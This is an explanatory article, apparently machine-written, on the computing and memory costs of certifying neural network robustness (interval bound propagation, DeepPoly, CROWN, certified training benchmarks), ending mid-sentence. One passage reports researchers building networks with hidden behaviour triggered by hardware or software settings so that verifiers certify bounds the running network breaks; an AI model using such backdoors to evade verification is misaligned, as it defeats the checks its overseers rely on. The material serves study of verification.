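# The computing and energy cost of certifying neural networks, and the architectures it rules out

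## What certification computes and where its cost arises

Certifying a neural network means proving mathematically how it behaves on a whole set of inputs, including untested ones. Researchers most often try to prove robustness, which for an image classifier means giving the same answer for a photograph and every slightly altered version of it. Such proofs take a great deal of computation, and researchers can still certify only small networks. A common benchmark network has seven layers and a little over ten million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while large language models have billions.

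A classifier of this kind is a function made of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, written Wx + b in matrix form, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The usual choice in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains why robustness became the most popular property to verify. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does it correctly, but it is easy to state exactly that the answer must not change when the picture barely changes.

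Ordinary networks fall far short of that demand. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a deliberate search can find a hardly perceptible change that makes a network misclassify an image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that moving each input value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, could change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the day. In the paper's best-known picture, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the label changes from "panda" to "gibbon".

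Their explanation is mostly that small changes to many input values add up. Suppose a neuron takes n input values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the neuron's sum by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so shifts of 0.007 change the sum by more than 1,000 times m. Newer networks still have this weakness. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) studies small image changes that make vision-language models produce false descriptions.

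### The robustness property

Take an image x with correct label y, and write f_i(x) for the network's score for class i. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the guarantee has to cover. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, state robustness as a minimisation problem:

m(x) = min [ f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) ]

The minimum runs over every input x′ within distance ε of x and every wrong class i. The bracketed term is the margin by which the correct class leads class i at x′. The network is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin is above zero, because the correct class then wins at every allowed x′.

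Two definitions of distance are common. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel value may change independently by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The same ε therefore allows very different changes under the two norms. For example, images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 3,072 values each, and moving all of them by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74.

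Testing every allowed image is infeasible. With 8-bit pixels and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, so there can be as many as 17^3,072 allowed images around a single photograph.

### Attacks and proofs approach the worst case from opposite sides

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores poorly against the others. Robust training would ideally reduce the worst-case loss L*, the highest loss that any allowed x′ produces. Computing L* exactly is as hard as finding the minimum margin, so in practice researchers bracket it:

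loss at an attacked input ≤ L* ≤ loss computed from a relaxation

An attack searches for a damaging input. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back into the allowed region if it falls outside. The final input is in the region, so L* is at least as high as the loss there. L* may be higher, because the search can stop at a local maximum. Adversarial training, which trains on the inputs an attack finds, therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

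*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the gap. An attack at ε = 0.1, with 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starting points, failed to change a small network's classification of a handwritten "eight". An exhaustive search of the same region found an image that the network classified as a "two".

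A certificate needs an upper bound on L*. If that bound still corresponds to a positive margin, no attack can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Relaxations provide such bounds by replacing the complicated set of values a layer can take with a simpler set that contains it. The simpler set also includes values the layer cannot take, so the bound tends to be pessimistic. A tight relaxation includes few of these impossible values.

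A network's accuracy under attack can be far higher than the accuracy that can be proved. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that runs the main training methods under common conditions, includes an adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network kept 98.97% accuracy under strong attack at ε = 0.1, but the researchers stopped trying to certify it after proving none of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. Ten images is a small sample, and a timeout is not evidence that the network is fragile. It may well be robust on most digits. Li and colleagues note that exact methods have certified high robustness for some small adversarially trained networks, but for a network of the benchmark's size, 1,000 seconds per image was not enough.

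### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, an input and a radius, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if robustness holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if the verifier returns "true" whenever robustness holds. Achieving both properties takes a lot of computation, but either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that runs an attack and returns "true" when the attack fails is complete.

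Exact certification is hard because of the ReLU. Over the allowed region, some neurons always receive positive inputs and some always negative ones, and for these the ReLU is a straight line. An unstable neuron can receive either, so an exact analysis may have to consider both cases, and k unstable neurons give up to 2^k combinations. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as De Palma (2026) recounts in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size. Complete verifiers usually work by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards those it can settle with little computation. Incomplete verifiers rely on a relaxation alone and accept "unknown" as a possible outcome. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even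 a fixed fraction of the radius that exact verification would.

A sound verifier's guarantee may not hold for the deployed network. Verifiers analyse the network using exact real arithmetic, while deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions affects the result. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that only certain hardware or software settings trigger, and every verifier they tested certified bounds that the running network then broke. They designed these networks to deceive, so the finding matters most to anyone who certifies a model from an untrusted supplier. Szász and colleagues also argue that guarantees for the deployed network would take considerably more computation. The computing requirements reported in the literature are for the weaker guarantee, which covers only the network in exact arithmetic.

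### The cheapest relaxation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one lower and one upper number for every neuron. At the input these are x − ε and x + ε. Suppose a layer's inputs lie between l and u. Split the weight matrix W into W⁺, which keeps the positive entries and sets the rest to zero, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. The layer's outputs then lie between

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

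The weights are split by sign because a negative weight reverses which end of the interval gives the smallest result, as Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its bounds are max(0, l′) and max(0, u′). Repeating these two steps to the last layer gives an interval for every class score. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others, the proof is finished.

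Mao and colleagues work through a toy network, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU turns that into [0, 2], and subtracting from 2 gives [0, 2] again, so y is never negative. The bounds are exact here, but often they aren't. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but IBP returns [−2, 2] because it tracks only the interval [0, 2] for each neuron, not the fact that their values are always equal. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and on deep networks the final intervals are often too wide to prove anything.

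IBP is attractive because it requires little computation. Gowal and colleagues rewrite the linear step in terms of the interval's centre μ and half-width r, which become Wμ + b and |W|r. This takes two matrix multiplications instead of the four needed with l and u, and the whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice. DeepPoly and CROWN bound each neuron by linear functions instead of fixed numbers, which retains some of the connections that IBP loses but requires much more computation.

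### Reading a certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust within ε. It can be interpreted only alongside the dataset, norm and radius. The table gives results from Mao and colleagues for one training method, MTL-IBP, which blends the loss under attack with the IBP loss. All radii use the ℓ∞ norm. TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs and many more classes.

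| Dataset and ε | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time | Certification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.18% | 98.37% | 1.9 hours | 1.9 hours |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74% | 93.90% | 1.5 hours | 12 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 10 hours | 75 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 6 hours | 16 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% | 27.73% | 42 hours | 1.4 hours |

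The hours come from two different graphics cards, so comparisons across rows are only rough. The accuracies differ so much that a certified accuracy of 64% could be strong or poor.

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. The CIFAR-10 network in the third row has a certified accuracy of 0.62% with IBP, 23.31% with CROWN-IBP, a somewhat tighter relaxation, and 64.41% with a complete verifier. The network and its true robustness are the same in all three cases. A low certified accuracy may reflect a fragile network or a low-compute proof method, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

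### Three separate costs

Certified training computes a bound on the worst-case loss at every weight update. A standard training step, which takes time T, consists of a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the corrections to the weights. According to Mao and colleagues, an IBP step takes 2T, and a step of adversarial training with M attack steps takes (M + 1)T. IBP, the fastest form of certified training, therefore takes less time than adversarial training with more than one attack step. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, they measured training times of about 35 minutes for IBP and just over four hours for adversarial training with PGD.

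A certificate usually covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so the verifier has to start again for every image. The CIFAR-10 run that took 75 hours averaged 27 seconds per image over 10,000 test images, whereas classifying an image takes a small fraction of a second. The time per image varies widely because the benchmark tries fast relaxations first and runs the complete verifier only on images they leave undecided. Other kinds of certificate distribute the computation differently. With a limit on the network's overall sensitivity (its Lipschitz constant), each check takes almost no computation. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, so it has to run the network on every copy.

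**Each round of tuning** repeats the computation for both training and certification, because properly judging a choice of training settings means training a network and then certifying it. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that IBP can require extensive experiments to find the right schedule for a new dataset, such as how quickly to raise ε during training.

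For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues list seven values for one setting, four for another and three each for two more, which makes 252 combinations. At 85 hours each, the full grid would take one graphics card almost two and a half years, so they used judgement to narrow the search. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) kept tuning to a minimum because complete verification required so much computation. They relied partly on measures that need less computation, such as the share of unstable neurons.

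Too little tuning can distort comparisons between methods. Earlier work reported a certified accuracy of 93.10% for IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Mao and colleagues got 93.18% from their own code with the same settings, and 93.80% after tuning. The best method in their benchmark reached 93.95%, so tuning raised IBP's accuracy by 0.62 percentage points, about four times the remaining gap of 0.15 points.

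## Why DeepPoly and CROWN cost far more than a training step

DeepPoly and CROWN usually give much tighter bounds than IBP, but on a fully connected network they can take thousands of times as much computation as a forward pass. This makes them close to impractical for a training run that processes millions of images, though still usable for checking a single image.

Two groups developed the methods at almost the same time. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) call the two mathematically identical. The methods do break one kind of tie differently, but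 they require the same amount of computation.

### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

Suppose the input y of a ReLU ranges from l to u. Only unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, need an approximation, because the corner of the ReLU's graph then falls inside the range. DeepPoly and CROWN enclose the graph between two lines:

λy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. Both methods pick whichever of 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the lines. That area is u(u − l)/2 for λ = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for λ = 1, so λ should be 1 when u is larger than −l and 0 when it is smaller. With l = −1 and u = 3, the areas are 6 and 2, so λ is 1. The rectangle that IBP uses for the same neuron has area 12. If u equals −l, the two areas are equal, and DeepPoly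 uses λ = 0 while CROWN uses λ = 1.

Keeping both lower lines would give a tighter enclosure, but the number of bounds would grow exponentially. Singh and colleagues point out that a neuron that adds up p unstable neurons with positive weights would have 2^p possible lower bounds, one for each way of choosing between the lines. Keeping only one lower line per neuron avoids this growth.

### Back-substitution in a small network

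The following example comes from the DeepPoly paper. Inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1], and a tiny network computes

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂)

Interval bounds place y₁ and y₂ in [−2, 2], so each ReLU outputs at most 2 and the upper bound on z is 4. No input produces z = 4, because that would require both y₁ = 2, which happens only at x₂ = 1, and y₂ = 2, which happens only at x₂ = −1.

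DeepPoly also starts from l = −2 and u = 2, which gives the upper line ReLU(y) ≤ ½y + 1 for both neurons. It then replaces y₁ and y₂ by their definitions before putting in any numbers:

z ≤ ½y₁ + ½y₂ + 2 = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen with interval bounds. The true maximum is 2, because z equals 2x₁ when both ReLUs are active and y₁ or y₂ when only one is, and none of these can exceed 2. The remaining error comes from the upper lines. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each ReLU outputs 1 but its upper line gives 1.5.

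This procedure is called back-substitution. In general, a neuron's upper bound is a weighted sum of earlier neurons. The verifier replaces each earlier neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. For a lower bound, it makes the opposite choice. The final upper bound has the form a·x + c, and its largest value within an ℓ∞ radius ε of an image x₀ is a·x₀ + c + ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. For an ℓ2 radius, the Euclidean length of a replaces ‖a‖₁. In the example, a = (1, 0), x₀ = (0, 0), c = 2 and ε = 1, which again gives 3.

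The tie-breaking rule affects the lower bound in this example. DeepPoly's λ = 0 gives z ≥ 0, which is exact, while CROWN's λ = 1 gives z ≥ y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ ≥ −2. IBP also gives 0, so its lower bound on this neuron is better than CROWN's. Because of cases like this, the claim that one method is tighter than another is mostly empirical. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) measured tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network as the area under the curve of the share of certified images against the radius. IBP scored 0.73 and CROWN 3.36.

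Back-substitution helps again at the output. The full network in the DeepPoly paper has two more ReLUs and two class scores, ReLU(z) + r + 1 and r, where r is the output of the other ReLU. Bounding the scores separately gives the ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap, so the verifier can't tell which score is higher. It therefore treats the difference between the scores as one more neuron and back-substitutes that. The r terms cancel, leaving a difference of at least 1, which proves that the first score is always higher.

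### Every neuron needs its own back-substitution

The lines around a ReLU depend on l and u, so a verifier must compute these bounds first. In the small example, they followed directly from the inputs. Deeper in a network, finding a neuron's range takes a separate back-substitution.

A verifier therefore works forwards through the network, tracing back through more layers each time. It computes ranges for layer 1 from the input and draws the layer-1 lines. Then it back-substitutes every neuron of layer 2 through layer 1, draws the layer-2 lines, back-substitutes every neuron of layer 3 through layers 2 and 1, and so on. The proof would still be valid with looser ranges, but *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) explains that the ranges determine whether a ReLU counts as stable and, if it doesn't, how much error it adds.

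Back-substitution for a whole layer is a series of matrix multiplications. Let W_k be the weight matrix of layer k. To bound layer m, the verifier starts with a coefficient matrix A equal to W_m, which has one row for each neuron of the layer, and then repeats

A ← A D_k W_k

for k = m − 1 down to 1. The diagonal matrix D_k holds the slopes of the lines that replace the ReLUs of layer k. Strictly, every row has its own D_k, because the choice between upper and lower line depends on the signs in that row. A separate running total collects the constants.

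Take a network with L layers, n neurons in each hidden layer, n inputs and n_L outputs. A forward pass multiplies a vector by an n × n matrix in each layer, which takes n² multiplications, or about Ln² in total. In back-substitution, A is itself an n × n matrix, so each step takes n³ multiplications, and layer m needs m − 1 steps. Over all hidden layers the number of steps adds up to about L²/2. The upper and lower bounds need separate coefficient matrices, which doubles this to L², so the hidden layers take about L²n³ multiplications. The output layer has only n_L rows and adds about Ln_Ln². The total is

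L²n³ + Ln_Ln² = Ln²(Ln + n_L)

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the same expression. Dividing it by the Ln² of a forward pass leaves a ratio of Ln + n_L. With ten layers, 1,000 neurons per layer and ten classes, the ratio is 10,010. The formula is approximate. Counting every multiplication for this network gives about 72 billion for certification and 9 million for a forward pass, a ratio of 8,000.

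The ratio also grows with the size of the network. Doubling the width quadruples the computation for a forward pass and multiplies it by eight for full CROWN. Doubling the depth doubles the computation for a forward pass and quadruples it for full CROWN.

Part of the extra computation comes from choosing λ freely. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, so both bounds share one set of coefficients. Zhang, Weng and colleagues compared the two methods on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer. CROWN took 16.7 seconds per image and Fast-Lin took 9.0, but CROWN certified an ℓ∞ radius that was 26% larger on average.

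Singh and colleagues note that a verifier can reduce computation by stopping a back-substitution partway and using the ranges it already has for the layer where it stops. If every neuron goes back at most k layers, the L² in the formula falls to roughly kL, but any cancellation that would have happened further back is lost. CROWN-IBP takes the hidden neurons' ranges from IBP and back-substitutes only from the outputs, which removes the L²n³ term.

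Finding the best bound that the lines allow requires solving a linear programme for every neuron. Back-substitution avoids this, and Müller and colleagues describe it as a greedy approximate solution. In the CROWN experiments on small networks, solving the linear programmes exactly was orders of magnitude slower.

### The comparison with backpropagation

Backpropagation, which computes gradients in training, works from the last layer towards the input, as DeepPoly and CROWN do. It also performs the same kind of step, multiplying by a diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes and then by a weight matrix, but it takes much less computation.

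Training reduces a single number, the loss, so backpropagation carries only one row of derivatives, one for each neuron in a layer, from the last layer to the first. Back-substitution starts again at every layer and carries a row for every neuron whose range it has to find, or about Ln rows in a network with L layers of n neurons. Carrying one row back to the input takes about as much work as a pass through the layers it crosses, so back-substitution takes roughly Ln times as much work as backpropagation.

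Backpropagation and back-substitution also use different slopes, so a gradient can't replace a bound. At a given image each ReLU is either on or off, so backpropagation uses a slope of 1 or 0, and the resulting gradient describes the network only very close to that image. Back-substitution takes its slopes from lines that bound the ReLU over the neuron's whole input range.

### Memory, and training through the bounds

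A forward pass stores one number per neuron, or about 4 kilobytes for a layer of 1,000 neurons at the usual four bytes per number. A coefficient matrix between two such layers has a million entries and takes 4 megabytes. All images in a batch share the same weights, but each needs its own coefficient matrices because the unstable neurons and their slopes vary from image to image.

This problem is worse for image classifiers because their early layers are large. One of the networks that Balauca and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 16,384 neurons in its first layer and 4,096 in its second. Stored in full, the coefficient matrix between them has 67 million entries and takes 268 megabytes for one image and one of the two bounds. A batch of 128 images needs 34 gigabytes. The whole network's 1.25 million parameters take only 5 megabytes.

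A verifier can discard each matrix after computing the next one, but training can't do this as easily because it has to compute how each weight affects the certified loss. This loss is the usual loss function applied to the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bounds on the other scores. A weight in the first layer affects these bounds directly, as an entry in the last matrix of every product. It also affects them indirectly, because changing it shifts the ranges of later neurons and therefore the slopes of their lines. For example, if training moves a neuron's range from [−2, 2] to [−2, 3], the slope of its upper line changes from 0.5 to 0.6, which changes every bound that passes through that neuron.

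Backpropagation therefore has to run through the entire bound computation, including its restarts. The gradient of a matrix product depends on both matrices, so the program has to store the coefficient matrices or recompute them. In the ten-layer example, full CROWN computes 72 large matrix products per image. Storing one matrix for each product takes 288 megabytes, or about 37 gigabytes for a batch of 128 images. The graphics cards that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used had 11 gigabytes of memory.

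Computing time increases in proportion. Backpropagating through a matrix product takes two more products, one for the gradient of each factor. This is also true of the layers in an ordinary training step, so differentiation multiplies both computing times by about the same factor. A training step with full CROWN therefore takes thousands of times T, as the bounds themselves do.

Researchers have run into the memory limit on fairly small networks. Jovanović and colleagues trained networks with five relaxations, and CROWN was the only one that ran out of memory on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Müller and colleagues report that implementations built on standard GPU matrix routines run out of memory at around 170,000 neurons, even without training.

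### Measured slowdowns are smaller than the formula's

The formula assumes fully connected layers, a row for every neuron, and hardware that performs every multiplication at the same speed. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and the resulting errors are mostly in the same direction.

Convolutional layers, which image classifiers mainly use, connect each neuron only to a small patch of the layer before. In an example from Müller and colleagues, a neuron depends on 3 × 3 positions one layer back and 4 × 4 positions two layers back. The rest of its row of coefficients is zero, so a program that skips the zeros has far less to compute and store. In the network with 16,384 first-layer neurons, each second-layer neuron depends on 1,024 of them, about 6%. The patches grow toward the input, which reduces the saving in computation and storage, and programs needed special software to achieve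 it. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019, GPUs had no efficient operation for multiplying two convolutional layers with a diagonal matrix in between. Existing programs either expanded a convolution into a full matrix or used sparse matrices, and both ran poorly on GPUs.

The verifier can also leave out the rows of neurons that IBP has already shown to be stable, meaning that their input never changes sign. A stable neuron's ReLU is exactly linear, so a more precise range wouldn't change its lines. If IBP shows that 90% of a layer's neurons are stable, the number of rows falls by a factor of ten. How much this helps depends on how the network was trained. Müller and colleagues' verifier combines interval analysis with back-substitution. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, a poster about it, reports large speed-ups over DeepPoly on most networks but none on networks trained with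 PGD attacks. Such networks presumably have too many neurons that intervals can't show to be stable.

Batching narrows the gap further. A GPU is fastest when it performs many identical operations at once, and a forward pass through a small network often leaves much of it idle. Back-substitution supplies thousands of rows to process together, so the GPU does more multiplications per second. CROWN-IBP roughly indicates the size of this effect. By operation count it should take up to ten times as long as IBP on a ten-class problem, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured 1.5 to 3.5 times. Some of that difference arises because their training computes the slower bound only while ε is rising.

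The same researchers timed the convex adversarial polytope of Wong and Kolter, an early training method based on linear relaxations. It uses the same bounding lines as Fast-Lin, and its back-substitution is very similar to CROWN's. The last column gives ratios calculated from the training times they measured.

| Dataset and network | IBP | Convex adversarial polytope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, 4–8 filters | 245 s | 1,708 s | 7 |
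| MNIST, 4 convolutional layers, 16–32 filters | 364 s | 35,518 s | 98 |
| MNIST, 3 convolutional layers, 64–128 filters | 1,032 s | 160,794 s | 156 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers, 8–16 filters | 734 s | 2,372 s | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32–64 filters | 1,407 s | 51,145 s | 36 |

The slowest run took almost 45 hours, against 17 minutes for IBP. That is 156 times as long as IBP and, since an IBP step takes about 2T, roughly 300 times as long as ordinary training. This agrees with the researchers' remark that such methods can slow training by a factor of hundreds. The slowdown is still far below 10,000, but these runs estimated the bounds from 50 random projections instead of computing them in full, so the number of rows no longer grew with the width of the layer. Without this estimate, the method would have been usable only on the smallest of these networks.

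Balauca and colleagues trained with DeepPoly itself, on a CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional layers and 281,000 parameters. The network has 6,144 hidden neurons. Those in the first layer get their ranges directly from the input, which leaves 2,048 that need back-substitution. A layer-by-layer count of multiplications, assuming convolutions are handled efficiently, suggests that computing the bounds takes about 2,000 times as much work as a forward pass. In practice, DeepPoly training used 2.2 GPU-hours for each pass over the training images, or about 350 GPU-hours for the full 160 passes. IBP took one hour on the same type of card, and adversarial training took an hour and a half. The researchers evaluated each loss at two slightly different settings of the weights, which doubled the training time. Without that doubling, DeepPoly would have taken about 175 times as long as IBP and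 about 350 times as long as ordinary training. The latter ratio is around a sixth of what the operation count suggests, probably in large part because ordinary training of such a small network leaves some of the GPU's capacity idle.

The same amount of computation seems modest for checking a trained network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues needed about a minute on a single processor core to find a certified radius for an image on a network with over 10,000 neurons, whereas Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours on a network with 300. But at 16.7 seconds per image, the time for the seven-layer network, one pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take one core nearly ten days. This somewhat overstates the time CROWN would need to compute bounds for one training pass, because the search for the largest radius computes them several times per image and training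 would compute them once. However, training would also have to differentiate the bounds and make a hundred or more passes.

GPUs have raised the limit but not removed it. The 1.25-million-parameter network took Balauca and colleagues about 700 GPU-hours on A100 data-centre cards. In 2024 they called DeepPoly training "still infeasible" for the seven-layer benchmark network, which has 17.2 million parameters. Mao and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in ten hours or less using MTL-IBP.

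## Certified training with cheaper bounds, and whether tight bounds are worth their price

Certified training of the seven-layer benchmark network became practical once researchers stopped back-substituting its hidden neurons. All six certified training methods that Mao and colleagues compare start from interval bounds instead. A training step then takes between 2T and a few dozen T, whereas full CROWN would take thousands of T. The bounds are looser, and some of the methods use numbers that aren't valid bounds. Yet networks trained this way have mostly been better than networks trained with tight bounds, and researchers only partly understand why.

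### CROWN-IBP and loss fusion

CROWN-IBP computes the hidden neurons' ranges with interval arithmetic, so it back-substitutes through the network once instead of once per layer. Its computation therefore grows linearly with depth rather than quadratically, but it still takes about n_L times the work of a forward pass, where n_L is the number of classes.

That factor is tolerable for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but not for the 200 of TinyImageNet, and Mao and colleagues note that the original CROWN-IBP can't scale to such datasets. A later refinement, loss fusion, removes it. Write d_i for the score of wrong class i minus the score of the correct class. The usual training loss is

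log(1 + Σ exp(d_i))

with the sum running over the wrong classes. CROWN-IBP back-substitutes each d_i separately, which takes one row of coefficients per class. Loss fusion treats the loss as one more layer of the network and bounds that single number. The exponential curve bends upwards, so between the lowest and highest possible values of d_i it lies below the straight line joining its two ends. Replacing every exponential by its line turns the sum into one weighted sum of the d_i, and a weighted sum needs only one row. A CROWN-IBP step with loss fusion takes 4T however many classes there are.

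CROWN-IBP training normally shifts from this tighter loss to the plain IBP loss as ε rises, so interval bounds alone can largely certify the final network.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

Three methods from 2023 and 2024 train on an estimate between the loss an attack finds and the loss that IBP computes. The estimate may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a small training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. The certificate is still valid because it comes from a sound verifier run after training.

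MTL-IBP takes the most direct route and averages the two losses:

(1 − τ) × attack loss + τ × IBP loss

The best weight τ depends heavily on the radius. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues used 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and 0.5 at ε = 8/255. IBP losses overestimate the worst-case loss so much that even 1% of an IBP loss strongly affects the network.

SABR applies IBP to a smaller region. It runs an attack to find a damaging input, places a small box around that input, and propagates intervals from the box alone. Because the box is narrower, the interval errors start smaller and end up smaller. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the tuned version trained with a region of radius 3/255 and a box one tenth as wide, so the intervals covered a radius of 0.3/255. At 8/255, the box was 70% as wide as the full region.

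TAPS splits the network into two parts. It propagates intervals through the first part to get a box of possible values at the split, then runs an attack on the second part within that box. The intervals overestimate the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. TAPS can be slow because it runs a separate attack for each class. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's small box.

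The next table gives the cost per training step that Mao and colleagues calculated. M is the total number of attack steps across all starting points, K is the number of classes, and t is the part of T that comes from the first section of a divided network.

| Method | Time per training step |
|---|---|
| Standard training | T |
| Adversarial training | (M + 1)T |
| IBP | 2T |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T |
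| SABR | (M + 2)T |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) |
| STAPS | TAPS + (M + 1)T |

With ten classes and ten attack steps, TAPS takes about 13T if the second part accounts for a tenth of the network's computation, and 56T if it accounts for half. MTL-IBP often takes much less computation than its formula suggests, because M can be small. Mao and colleagues found that a single attack step, repeated from three starting points, worked best for MTL-IBP in all but one setting, and that more steps lowered certified accuracy.

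### What the extra computation bought

The same benchmark includes measured training times. Each cell below gives the hours on one graphics card and then the certified accuracy. The times in the middle column come from an older card than the others.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3.3 h, 55.99% | 3.1 h, 35.28% | 19 h, 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 7.5 h, 57.11% | 5.8 h, 32.59% | 56 h, 22.14% |
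| SABR | 6.7 h, 63.61% | 11 h, 35.34% | 31 h, 20.96% |
| TAPS | 31 h, 61.27% | 9.2 h, 35.25% | 78 h, 21.58% |
| STAPS | 13 h, 64.21% | 28 h, 35.11% | 92 h, 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 10 h, 64.41% | 6.1 h, 35.41% | 42 h, 27.73% |

CROWN-IBP took two to three times as long as IBP, close to the factor of two in the formula. Methods with long attacks took less time than expected from their formulas. For example, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 used ten steps from each of three starting points. Its formula gives 31T, or 15.5 times as long as IBP, but the measured ratio was 5.8. This is probably partly because an attack step needs derivatives only for the input, not for the weights. IBP also needs an extra pass over the unaltered images to set the scaling factors in the normalisation layers. TAPS was slowest on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where its best version used attacks for five of the network's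 six ReLU layers, compared with only one at 8/255.

At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, MTL-IBP took three times as long to train as IBP and certified 8.4 percentage points more of the test images. At 8/255, it took twice as long, but the two methods had nearly the same certified accuracy. Over three runs with different random seeds, MTL-IBP averaged 35.23% and IBP 34.99%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. MTL-IBP had higher standard accuracy at this radius, at 54.28% against 48.51%.

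IBP works as well as it does because training adapts the network to the bound. Intervals prove almost nothing about an ordinary network, but on the CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained with IBP at 2/255, intervals alone certify 54.22% of images, and a complete verifier raises this only to 55.99%. The adaptation reduces accuracy on unaltered images to 67.49%, compared with 91.27% for the same architecture with standard training. Adding attacks to the loss relaxes the constraints that IBP places on the weights, which raises standard accuracy but leaves more work for the verifier.

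### Warm-up schedules

A step of 2T takes little computation, but for several years certified training needed a great many steps. Training with IBP at the full radius from the start tends to diverge or get stuck at a useless solution. Researchers therefore begin with the ordinary loss and gradually raise ε from zero to its target, a phase called warm-up. One earlier CROWN-IBP run on CIFAR-10 used 2,000 epochs (passes over the training images), 900 of them for warm-up.

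Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced the problem to two causes. Interval bounds explode in a network with ordinary starting weights. A layer with n inputs per neuron changes the average width of the intervals by a factor of

(n/2) × average absolute weight

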